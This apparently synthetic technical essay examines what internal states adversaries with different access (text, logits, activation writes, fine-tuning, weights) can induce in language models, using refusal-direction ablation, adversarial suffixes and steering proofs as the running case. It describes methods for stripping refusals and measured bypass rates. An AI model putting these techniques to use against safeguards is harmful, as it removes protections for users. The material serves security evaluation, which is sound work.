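# Adversary access levels and the internal states each can induce in a language model

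## Internal states, reachable sets and kinds of access

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and safety researchers test whether the refusals hold. Many tests use only text, which is all an ordinary customer can send. In others, the researcher alters numbers inside the model's neural network while it runs. If the model misbehaves only after such an alteration, the finding may be a serious vulnerability or may have little bearing on the deployed product, depending on who else could put the model in the same internal state and what access they would need.

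Refusal is a well-known example. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found, in each model's internal activations, one direction that separates harmful instructions from harmless ones. Erasing that direction made the models largely stop refusing a set of 100 harmful instructions, nearly all of which they had refused before. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. Erasing the direction barely changed general ability. A version of Llama-3 70B with the erasure built into its weights scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, against 79.9% for the original, though it lost 2.3 points on TruthfulQA, a test about common falsehoods.

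The researchers could erase the direction because they had these models on their own machines. Someone typing into a chat window cannot do that, but the same paper includes a string of ordinary text that suppresses the same direction in one small model. The result may therefore matter even to a company that sells only chat access.

### What a model holds while it runs

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector for each token, the token's embedding. That vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out some details, layer $l$ updates the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ in two steps:

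$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP step processes each position separately. The vector at a given layer and position is an internal state, or activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for every possible next token, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the input, and repeats the process.

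Activation steering means adding a chosen vector to the activations, or removing one from them, during this process. To get their vector, Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the activations of each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They did this at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the candidate that worked best on separate instructions. If $\hat{r}$ is that vector scaled to length one, erasing it means replacing every activation $x$ with

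$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$$

which leaves no component along $\hat{r}$ and everything else as it was. Fine-tuning works differently. It trains the model further on new examples and so changes the weights, the stored parameters that the model applies to every input.

### Reachable sets

The reachable set $R(A, M)$ contains all internal states that an adversary with access $A$ can cause in model $M$. For an adversary who can write any text, and for one chosen layer,

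$$R(\text{text}, M) = \{\, h_M(s) : s \in \mathcal{V}^{\leq K} \,\}$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary, $K$ the longest input the model accepts, and $h_M(s)$ the state at the last position of the token sequence $s$. Text that the model generates itself also consists of tokens, so the formula covers states that arise in the middle of a reply. The set is enormous but finite, while the space of possible vectors is continuous. Most vectors therefore correspond to no text at all, and Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove under stated assumptions that steered states almost surely fall among them.

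That result concerns exact reachability, meaning that the adversary produces exactly $h$. An evaluator may care about a looser standard. A state $h$ is nearly reachable if $R(A, M)$ contains some $h'$ with $\lVert h - h' \rVert \leq \varepsilon$, for a distance $\varepsilon$ that the evaluator must state and justify. It is functionally reachable if $R(A, M)$ contains any state from which the model behaves the same way, however far that state is from $h$. A nearby state is guaranteed to produce similar behaviour only if the network responds smoothly in that region. A single vector also does not determine what the model does next, because attention draws on other positions too, so a claim that two states produce the same behaviour has to cover the states at all positions.

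Thinking of a prompt as a kind of steering makes functional reachability easier to picture. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) makes this precise by comparing the activations of a fixed reply after a plain prompt with those after a prompt with an added instruction. The difference is a steering vector for each token of the reply. Unlike the constant vector of ordinary steering, it depends in a complicated way on the weights, both prompts and the reply so far. Text and steering vectors both change the residual stream, and the open question is which states text can produce there.

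In at least one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, text can produce a state with much the same effect as erasing the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues took 128 harmful instructions that the model refuses and ran each one three times: unchanged, with an adversarial suffix (an optimised, mostly meaningless string), and with a random suffix of the same length. The refusal direction stayed strong with the random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions, and the model complied. The researchers point out that they tested only one suffix in one small model.

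An adversary can use a reachable state only if they can find an input that produces it. A reachable state is findable if the adversary can discover such an input with the resources available to them. Trying every prompt is not feasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ prompts of twenty tokens. Permission to read the logits can help the search by showing whether the latest attempt came closer to the target state than the one before, although it adds no states to the reachable set.

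### What each kind of access reads and writes

| Access | Reads | Writes | Reachable set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, user's turn only | Replies | The user's words | States of inputs that fit the developer's fixed template |
| Text, with system prompt and roles | Replies | Also the standing instructions and earlier turns | A larger part of the text states |
| Text, with the opening words of the reply | Replies | Also the start of the model's own turn | Larger again, still only token sequences |
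| Logits | Scores of possible next tokens, sometimes only the top few | Nothing beyond text | Same as the text access that comes with it |
| Visible activations | Internal states at some or all layers | Nothing beyond text | Same as the text access that comes with it |
| Images | Replies | Pixels, which an encoder turns into input vectors | States that follow from vectors the encoder can produce |
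| Soft prompts | Replies, often gradients | Input vectors, chosen freely | A continuum at the input; at later layers, whatever the network computes from it |
| Written activations | Usually activations as well | Any vector at the permitted layers and positions, for one chosen input | Any vector at the written layer |
| Fine-tuning service | Replies of the tuned model | Training examples, which alter the weights for all inputs | Text states of every model the service will produce |
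| Full weights | Everything in the model | Everything in the model | Any vector |

The kinds of access in the table are only partially ordered. Full access to the weights ranks above every other kind and plain text access ranks below most of them, but in several pairs between these, neither kind permits everything the other does. An attacker who sees logits gains no new way to change the model's internal states, while a fine-tuning customer can change the model's behavior but may never see logits. The same customer can't set an activation on one chosen input, because training examples change the weights, which act on every input. An attacker who can write activations can do this, but without changing the weights.

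Attackers with different access can try to stop a model from refusing in different ways. A text attacker looks for a suffix, and logits may speed up the search. Someone with write access to activations can erase the refusal direction outright. A fine-tuning customer tries to train the refusals away. Someone who holds the weights can edit them so that no component adds the direction to the residual stream, which Arditi and colleagues show is equivalent to erasing it at run time. A model could withstand one of these attacks and fail against another, so a developer cannot use the order of access levels alone to decide which level should determine the standard the model must meet.

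### Auditors' labels and why they fit attackers badly

Most published schemes for access come from auditing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows three terms from software testing. An auditor with black-box access sends inputs and studies outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as input embeddings, activations or sampling probabilities. White-box access is full access, including weights, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. The paper also defines "outside-the-box" access to code, data and documents, and "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor may run any process on the system but cannot copy its parameters.

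The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box mean different things in different papers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) bases three access levels on them, AL1 to AL3. Its table of methods lists fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, alongside viewing logits and activations, and reserves white-box for changing activations and fine-tuning with a custom loss function. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a grey-box investigator has a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records but no access to model internals. "The model failed under grey-box access" could therefore mean that someone retrained the model or that someone read its logs.

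*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by listing sampling (including logits), fine-tuning, model internals and weights as separate kinds of access that a company may grant. It also ranks four AI Assurance Levels, but by how much confidence an audit deserves. The list is the better model for describing attackers, although it groups logits with ordinary queries, and an attacker may well have only the queries.

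Even if the access labels were stable, they would describe auditors rather than attackers. Auditors negotiate their access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) explains the result as a balance between trade secrets, security, privacy and the auditor's limited resources. An attacker has whatever the product exposes, plus whatever they can steal. The safeguards that Charnock and colleagues propose for deeper access include non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts and supervised rooms, which restrain people who have signed a contract and want to keep their reputation.

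Evaluators can have more access than attackers in some ways and less in others. Charnock and colleagues count as black-box access the use of model versions without harmlessness training and the ability to turn safety classifiers on or off, neither of which a normal account provides. But the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less with the model before release, while an attacker can keep trying for as long as it is on sale.

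### What OpenAI and Anthropic expose in late 2026

Both companies have narrowed what customers can write. Anthropic used to let them "prefill" a reply by writing its opening words for the model to continue. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended this for skipping preambles and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Recent models no longer allow it. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, a prefilled reply returns an error, as does trying to force the model to call a tool. Customers still write the system prompt and the messages, though safety classifiers can decline a request to Fable 5.1.

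Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5.2 has the same interface as 5.1, with a check that catches edits to earlier turns. Anthropic returns the model's reasoning to customers as encrypted blocks, which they send back with the next message. For affected accounts, changing the system prompt, tools or messages before such a block produces an error. The customer can drop the block and proceed, but the model then no longer sees that reasoning. These customers' control over roles is therefore conditional, since they can rewrite the history only if they give up the reasoning that followed it.

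OpenAI is winding down its self-serve fine-tuning. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start, and since 2 July, those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the preceding 60 days have been unable to create new jobs. Active customers will lose the ability to create jobs on 6 January 2027. Models they have already trained will keep working until the underlying model retires, which is 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A customer who trained a harmful version of GPT-4.1 on 5 January would therefore have nine days to use it, unless they had a special arrangement for dedicated capacity.

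Access to logits is less clear. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users of OpenAI's API quote an error message stating that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities, the form in which providers usually share logits. OpenAI notes that reasoning can be switched off in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If the rule from the thread still holds, Astra and 6.1 Sol return no log-probabilities. An evaluator could best find out whether GPT-6 Sol and Luna return them by sending a request.

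Anyone who runs an open-weights model has every kind of access in the table and can pass some of them on to others. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in for vLLM, a popular program for serving models. The plug-in offers "passive programming", which captures internal states without changing the output, and "active programming", which alters those states. For steering, each request can override the operator's choice of layers, vector and coefficient. An operator who left that option open to the public would apparently give people without the weights write access to activations.

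### Recording a finding

Before testing a finding against any of these adversaries, an evaluator needs to record it in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. The right-hand column shows such a record for the refusal case.

| Entry | What to write down | Refusal case |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name, checkpoint or API version, date | A named open model, for example Qwen 1.8B Chat |
| Layer | Each layer, and the point within it | Every layer, before and after the attention step |
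| Positions | Which tokens, including generated ones | Every position |
| Vector and size | Source of the vector; size of the change relative to normal activations | Difference of two averages; the change removes each activation's whole component along it |
| Behaviour | Prompts, settings, judge, rates with and without the change | 100 harmful instructions; always the likeliest token, up to 512 tokens; a phrase list and the classifier Llama Guard 2 as judges |
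| Access used | What the researcher read and wrote | Read activations to compute the direction, wrote activations to remove it |

The version matters most for models behind an API, because a provider can update them without notice. For that reason, Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise keeping transcripts, timestamps and the API version. Layers and positions matter because the same phrase can describe different interventions. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) also removes a refusal direction, but only at the input of a single layer, which contains the contributions of the embedding and all earlier components. This requires write access at one place in the network instead of everywhere. The vector's source also belongs in the record. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) tests whether steering success changes when only the source varies: a prompt alone,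 a prompt with its answer, or an answer alone, read at different token positions.

A steering coefficient of 8 is hard to interpret without the lengths of the steering vector and the activations it is added to. A usable measure of an intervention's size is $\lVert x' - x \rVert / \lVert x \rVert$, averaged over the positions changed. When the intervention erases a direction, this ratio equals the absolute cosine between the activation and that direction, so it varies between inputs. A control is also useful, because any large enough change to the activations will disturb a model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) compares no intervention, removal of the fitted direction and removal of a random one. Removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one half of the data and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour under study persisted. Removing the fitted direction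 left only 9 instances of the behaviour in the first half and 5 in the second.

Details of a steering experiment that look incidental can change its result a great deal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, on 100 harmful instructions that it normally refuses. It complied with 39% when they kept the original reasoning, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. When they pasted in that new reasoning and switched the steering off, it still complied with 48%. The last figure matters for access because only the text was altered in that condition. The results come from a single model, but a record that said only "steering defeats refusal" would not distinguish the four conditions.

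System prompts can matter as much. After the refusal direction was edited out of its weights, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of test requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without one. For Qwen 7B, the rates were 79.2% with the default prompt and 74.8% without one. The judge needs an entry too, because the choice of judge can also affect the measured rates. Yang and colleagues compared two judges with human labels on 50 responses. A list of stock refusal phrases recognised 36% of the refusals, and a classifier model recognised 84%.

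The access entry should list the access needed to discover an attack separately from the access needed to use it. Arditi and colleagues needed access to the model's internals both to find the refusal direction and to remove it. An attacker who searches for a suffix may need the weights of some model during the search, but anyone who can send text can use the suffix afterwards.

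## Checking whether any prompt can produce the exact state

Once the finding is recorded, an evaluator can ask the narrowest question about text access, which is whether any prompt puts the model into exactly the recorded state. A prompt can almost never do this for a state produced by steering. Most of the proof comes from two recent papers, and the results of a search on three small models are consistent with it. It is less clear how much this matters for safety, since a prompt may cause the same behaviour from a different state.

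### Finitely many points in a continuous space

A state is a list of numbers (2,048 in Llama-3.2-1B). Text can produce only finitely many of these lists, which we call natural states, so a vector drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, has probability zero of exactly equaling a natural state.

The same counting argument covers most steered states. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ with coefficient $\lambda$ at one layer, the layers below run as usual, so the steered state of prompt $s$ at position $i$ is $r_i(s) + \lambda v$. As $\lambda$ changes, this state moves along a straight line, so it equals any given natural state for at most one value of $\lambda$. Therefore, only finitely many values of $\lambda$ can produce a state that some prompt also produces. This holds for any nonzero $v$, whatever the architecture or training.

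However, researchers do not pick $v$ and $\lambda$ at random. They often compute $v$ from natural states and then add or subtract it exactly once. Such a vector might lead from one natural state to another for structural reasons. In the extreme case, $v$ is the difference between the states of two prompts, and adding it to one state gives the other. Showing that ordinary steering vectors do not do this requires knowing how the states of different prompts relate.

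### Why two prompts almost never share a state

The starting point is a theorem by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They prove that any two different prompts almost surely give a transformer different states at the last token. A map with this property is called injective. Their proof fixes two prompts $s$ and $s'$ and looks for weights $\theta$ that would make them collide, meaning that the function

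$$h(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

equals zero.

This function is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series around every point. Matrix products, softmax, layer normalisation and the common activation functions are all real-analytic, and combining them preserves the property. Nikolaou and colleagues looked up the activation functions of 18 well-known models and found that all of them are real-analytic. A real-analytic function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero, like a curve on a sheet of paper, which has no area. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one setting of the weights, called a witness, for which $h$ is above zero. The witness can be as artificial as one likes.

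For any two different prompts, some choice of weights produces different final states. If the prompts end in different tokens, it is enough to switch off every layer and give those two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts differ in length, different position vectors for their last positions are enough. If they differ only somewhere earlier, one attention head can copy the token at the first difference into the last position. The two prompts therefore collide only on a set of weights with measure zero. Developers draw a model's initial weights from a continuous distribution, so the weights fall in that set with probability zero. Because there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

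Training could still spoil this if a gradient step squeezed a whole region of weight settings onto the collision set. A step with learning rate $\eta$ sends $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, and the determinant of its Jacobian measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume. The determinant is real-analytic too, so one witness is again enough. Nikolaou and colleagues use the point where all weights are zero. From the eigenvalues they derive there, the determinant is

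$$\det\big(I - \eta \nabla^2 L(0)\big) = \big(1 - \eta^2 \lVert w \rVert^2\big)^d$$

where $d$ is the width of the model and $w$ is the difference between a uniform guess over the vocabulary and the training target. Since $\lVert w \rVert$ is below one and the theorem requires $\eta$ to lie between zero and one, the determinant is positive. A step therefore cannot flatten a region of positive volume, and the same holds after any finite number of steps. The theorem covers gradient descent on the full data, on mini-batches and on single examples. Its statement does not mention Adam, the optimiser behind most large models, which carries running averages from one step to the next. I would not expect Adam to create collisions, but it needs its own proof.

 

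Experimental results are consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no collisions, meaning no two states within $10^{-6}$ of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs in each of two models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-3-1B. They again found no collisions. The closest pairs they inspected were mostly code snippets that differed only in line breaks at the end.

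### Recovering a prompt from its states

If every prompt produces unique states, the states identify the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues use this in SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its states. SIPIT needs the states at every position of one layer, and it relies on each state depending only on the tokens up to its position.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "a b a". SIPIT runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" and compares each resulting state with the observed state at position one. Only "a" matches. It then compares "a a", "a b" and "a c" with the state at position two, where "a b" matches. Testing three candidates at position three gives "a b a". This takes at most nine trials, while a search over whole prompts could take 27. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$, SIPIT needs at most $T|\mathcal{V}|$ trials, compared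 with up to $|\mathcal{V}|^T$ for the search over whole prompts.

SIPIT uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took 3,890 seconds. SIPIT still finds the right token from noisy states if the error in each state is less than half the smallest distance between the states of two candidate tokens.

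Recovering the input is much harder from the last token's state alone. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, trained decoders to rebuild 512-token inputs from that one vector. For a transformer trained to predict the next token, the decoder identified 5.0% of the input tokens, barely more than the 4.7% for an untrained transformer. This result is consistent with the theorem. Badger accepts that distinct inputs almost always have distinct embeddings, but calls a model invertible only if someone can find the inverse with a feasible amount of computing. Similarly, a prompt that produces a given state may exist even if finding it would take an infeasible amount of computing.

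### Three results about steered states

Mishra and colleagues apply the same method to steering. They ask whether the steered state of prompt $s$ at position $i$ can equal the natural state of some prompt $s'$ at position $k$. For steering at a single layer with the coefficient absorbed into $v$, their collision function is

$$g(\Theta) = \lVert r_k(s';\Theta) - r_i(s;\Theta) - v \rVert^2$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the weights. It is zero exactly when the two states coincide. Because $g$ is real-analytic, a single witness again shows that collisions have probability zero.

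For a random steering vector, a witness is easy to find, because setting $v$ to zero turns $g$ into the function from the injectivity proof, which is already known to be positive somewhere. The counting argument above gives the same result for any fixed model.

Most steering vectors used in practice, such as the refusal direction, are differences of means and depend on the weights. The witness therefore has to be a setting of the weights at which adding $v$ to the steered prompt's state does not produce the other prompt's state. Suppose the prompts hold different tokens at the position in question. Mishra and colleagues switch off all the layers and give the steered prompt's token and the other prompt's token orthogonal embeddings, $e_1$ and $e_2$ respectively. A collision would then require $v = e_2 - e_1$, which happens only if all prompts in one contrast set end in one of these tokens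 and all prompts in the other set end in the other token. More varied contrast sets rule this out, so $g$ is positive. Similar constructions handle prompts compared at different positions and prompts that differ only in an earlier token.

An adversarially chosen vector can force a match. If $v^* = r_k(s') - r_i(s)$, the steered state at position $i$ equals a natural state by construction. But a second match at the next position, with the same vector, would require

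$$r_{k+1}(s') - r_k(s') = r_{i+1}(s) - r_i(s)$$

so the states of both prompts would have to change by exactly the same amount from one token to the next. Mishra and colleagues prove that this almost surely does not happen. A steering vector can therefore imitate another prompt at one position, but the imitation breaks down at the next.

### Searching for the missing prompts

To test the theory, Mishra and colleagues ran SIPIT on three small chat models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion). They subtracted a refusal vector on ten harmful prompts, and added an "evil" persona vector on ten questions such as how to get ahead in a career. They added the persona vector at the middle layer, with a coefficient of 2 for Qwen and 1 for the other two models, whose output was unusable at 2.

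SIPIT recovered the prompts from their natural states in all three models. On steered states, it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt. A model has only as many possible states at the first position as its vocabulary has tokens, so SIPIT can check them all. If none matches, no prompt of any length can reproduce the steered states from the first position onwards. A prompt might still produce them at later positions, after other tokens. The theorem covers that case, but SIPIT does not, because it assumes that both prompts have the same length. The researchers also tried prompts that begin with many examples of compliance, but none matched.

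They then made SIPIT accept the nearest token at each position, even when no token matched. In most cases this recovered the original prompt exactly, and in the rest the result differed at only a few positions. When they ran these reconstructed prompts without steering, the models behaved normally, refusing the harmful requests and giving ordinary career advice.

Mishra and colleagues interpret this as evidence that steering shifts the activations in a way no other prompt can imitate. SIPIT's tolerance of noise could explain much of this more modestly, since a steering vector acts as noise of a fixed size. If the vector is short compared with the distances between tokens' states, the nearest token will be the original one, whatever the vector does to the model's behaviour. But SIPIT also recovered the original prompt at high coefficients, where that guarantee may no longer hold, so the vector's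 size may not fully explain the result.

### Differences between the proof and real models

The proofs describe transformers that add a learned vector for each absolute position, and several witnesses use hand-chosen values for those vectors. The three tested models instead use rotary embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors inside attention by an angle that depends on position. This makes attention weights depend on the distance between tokens, but adds no positional information to the value vectors that attention copies.

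This difference produces exceptions. For example, a rotary model with no special token at the start gives the prompts "a" and "a a" the same last-token state at every layer, whatever its parameters. This is because attention at the second position of "a a" averages two identical vectors, so the result is the same for any attention weights. No witness exists, and injectivity fails for this pair. The result about adversarial vectors also fails, since a vector that turns the state of "a" into that of "b" also turns every state of "a a a" into the corresponding state of "b b b".

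Chat prompts avoid this problem because their templates always contain several different tokens. It is also not hard to construct new witnesses for injectivity for models such as Llama, whose prompts open with a token that occurs nowhere else. An attention head that attends evenly to all $T$ tokens gives the opening token a weight of $1/T$, which separates prompts of different lengths. A head whose weights vary with distance separates prompts that have the same tokens in a different order. The steering theorems need a similar repair before they formally apply to rotary models, but the argument that only finitely many coefficients can cause a match applies unchanged because it doesn't use positions.

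Mishra and colleagues also assume that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a contrast set, and they consider this true of all practical sets. As written, the assumption is false for chat models, because a chat template puts identical special tokens at the start of every prompt, and usually at the end too, where researchers often read the activations.

The conclusion still holds because both contrast sets share the template. In the witness with embeddings $e_1$ and $e_2$, a final token common to all prompts contributes equally to both averages and cancels. The steering vector is then zero at that witness, and $g$ equals $\lVert e_2 - e_1 \rVert^2$, which is positive. The witness would fail only if each set were uniform and the two sets differed, for example if every harmful prompt ended in one token and every harmless prompt in another. An evaluator can check the contrast sets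 for this pattern in a few minutes.

In the refusal record from the previous section, Arditi and colleagues erased a direction, whereas the theorems cover adding a fixed vector. Mishra and colleagues tested refusal by subtracting the vector (a coefficient of $-1$). An erased state has a component of exactly zero along the refusal direction, so a matching prompt would have to produce a state exactly perpendicular to that direction. A collision function for this case would also be real-analytic, and the result would probably carry over, but the proof would need its own witness.

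### Finite precision

Computers store activations with a limited number of bits, and Mishra and colleagues state that their theorem does not cover the effects of this rounding. Rounding matters in principle because it makes the number of possible states finite. At 16 bits per number, a state of Llama-3.2-1B takes up 32,768 bits, and each token chosen from its vocabulary of about 128,000 supplies about 17 bits. Prompts of about 2,000 tokens therefore outnumber the states the model can represent, and some of them must share a last-token state. With rounding, counting alone can no longer rule out that a prompt produces a given steered state.

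Matching a whole sequence of states remains much harder. The attacker gains 17 bits of choice with each additional token but must match 32,768 bits for each additional state. By this rough count, a full context of 131,072 tokens provides enough choice to specify about 68 arbitrary states in a row, and many replies contain more than that. The count is not a proof, because neither natural nor steered states are spread evenly over the possible values.

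Tests at lower numerical precision have mostly supported the exact result. Mishra and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of Llama-3.2-1B quantised to four-bit integers, and steered states again stayed far from the natural states of all tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues quantised the weights of three models to four or eight bits and found no collisions between prompts. The smallest distance at the last layer grew by a factor of 1.5 to 5.2. Rounding the activations is a more direct test. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models with eight-bit activations, but a modest number with four-bit activations, mostly in deeper layers. These collisions between natural states show that injectivity can fail under heavy rounding, but they don't show that text can reach steered states.

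Exact equality is also hard to test on a real server, because models often process several inputs in one batch and the same prompt can give slightly different activations in different batches. Mishra and colleagues therefore counted a match when the nearest token was roughly ten times closer than the next one, and confirmed exact matches separately by running inputs one at a time.

### How little exact equality settles

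Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length one billionth to a model's internal state. In exact arithmetic, almost surely no prompt produces the resulting state, yet the model will behave just as it does without the vector. A vector that removes all refusals also fails the test. Since harmless and dangerous vectors get the same result, an evaluator cannot use the test to decide which findings to worry about.

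Different internal states can also produce the same behaviour. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large families of different steering vectors have effects on behaviour that nobody could tell apart, even with access to the internals at one layer. An attacker does not need to reproduce the exact state the evaluator recorded if many others would produce the same behaviour.

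Mishra and colleagues at one point say their result shows that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour, but their theorems are about internal states and do not establish this. Elsewhere they acknowledge that a text attack may break a model's safeguards without resembling steering, and the suffix that suppressed refusal in Qwen 1.8B shows that text can sometimes have a similar effect to steering. Their narrower conclusion, that success with steering is not by itself evidence that a prompt can do the same, is better supported.

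For an added steering vector, an evaluator can write "no exact prompt expected" in the record without running a search, but should not close the finding on that basis. If the researcher instead copied an activation at one position from the model's run on another prompt, the researcher already has a prompt that produces the exact state at that position.

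## Checking whether a prompt can come close enough to matter

A defender learns little from testing whether a prompt can reproduce the recorded state exactly. They learn more by measuring how close a prompt can bring the model to that state, and by testing whether any prompt can cause the recorded behaviour, even from a different state.

### Choosing a tolerance

A sensible tolerance is the distance a state can move before the model's output changes. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, measured this in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They took the state at the last token of a ten-token input and rotated it towards a random direction, keeping its length fixed. To measure the effect they used the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. It barely changed until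 the rotation reached about 40°. Rotating a vector $a$ by an angle $\alpha$ moves it a distance of

$$\lVert a(\alpha) - a \rVert = 2\,\lVert a \rVert \sin(\alpha/2)$$

so 40° corresponds to 68% of the vector's own length. Heimersheim and Mendel call such a flat area an activation plateau. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real states had no plateau, and the output began to change at once.

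According to the write-up, this might only mean that GPT-2 behaves oddly away from its usual states, but later work found a similar pattern in other models. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the states of two prompts after the first layer and moved in a straight line from one to the other. When the prompts had different continuations, the output stayed nearly constant, jumped once, and stayed nearly constant again, but it changed at a steady rate when the prompts differed only in ending with "mist" or "dust". Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump grew steeper with training and with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, except in Gemma. The jump was smoother when the researchers changed the state after the seventh layer, so a tolerance measured at one layer does not apply at another.

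The tolerance may not carry over from natural states to steered ones either. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, built artificial states from directions extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into simpler parts. These states had no plateaus like those around real ones. A steered state is artificial too, so the tolerance around it could be much smaller than around the original prompt's state.

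Direction matters as well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, define a "plateau-breaking angle" as the smallest rotation at which the response in a late layer passes a threshold. They abandoned a single threshold for all directions because the most sensitive directions produced up to about 70 times the response of the least sensitive. Directions that represent a concept, such as gender or wealth, were more sensitive than mixtures of two such directions, but the difference was small. With their typical fitted exponent of 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go only about 5% further before the plateau breaks.

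An evaluator can avoid a universal radius by testing the gap that matters. Let $h^*$ be the steered state and $h'$ the state that a candidate prompt produces. The evaluator sets the model's state to

$$h(t) = h^* + t\,(h' - h^*)$$

at all the recorded positions, increases $t$ from 0 to 1, and notes where the behaviour disappears. If it disappears at $t = 0.3$, a better prompt from the same direction would have to close about 70% of the gap.

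The model's behaviour is a safer criterion than a fixed KL divergence threshold, such as the 0.5 that Heimersheim and Mendel used in part of their work. Suppose a model gives 55% probability to a first word that begins a refusal and 45% to one that begins an answer. Swapping the two probabilities changes the likeliest reply from a refusal to an answer, yet the KL divergence is only 0.02. A change of wording could also produce a divergence above 0.5 while the model still refuses.

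More recent work by Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, describes a region instead of a radius. They passed circles of states through several layers of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and measured where the layers squeezed neighbouring states together and where they pulled them apart. Natural states lay in separate basins, divided by ridges where the layers pulled neighbouring states apart. Pairs of artificial states with similar statistics generally shared one basin. A classifier based on ridge height distinguished natural from artificial states with scores of 0.94 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

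One paper reports two basins along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct, one for refusals and one for compliant replies. Moving the state at the first token of a reply into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue, and the states of later tokens then fell into the same basin without further steering. The paper shows this on only a couple of example requests, and it induces a refusal, whereas an attacker usually wants to remove one. Still, the result suggests testing whether any wording of a harmful request lands in the compliant basin, which harmless requests routinely reach, rather than measuring distance alone.

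Finlayson and colleagues also injected artificial states and tracked how their lengths grew through the layers. After enough layers, the growth approached that of natural states, which they interpret as the network correcting errors. A steered state could therefore be far from every natural state at the layer where the researcher adds the vector, but closer to some of them a few layers later, so the distance is worth measuring at both points.

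### Counting prompts and cells

A rough count shows how much of the space short prompts must miss. Suppose a state has 4,096 coordinates and the evaluator divides the range of each one into $2^b$ intervals. This makes $2^{4096b}$ cells. With 17 bits per token from a vocabulary of 128,000, the number of prompts catches up with the number of cells at a length of about

$$n = \frac{4096\,b}{\log_2 128{,}000}$$

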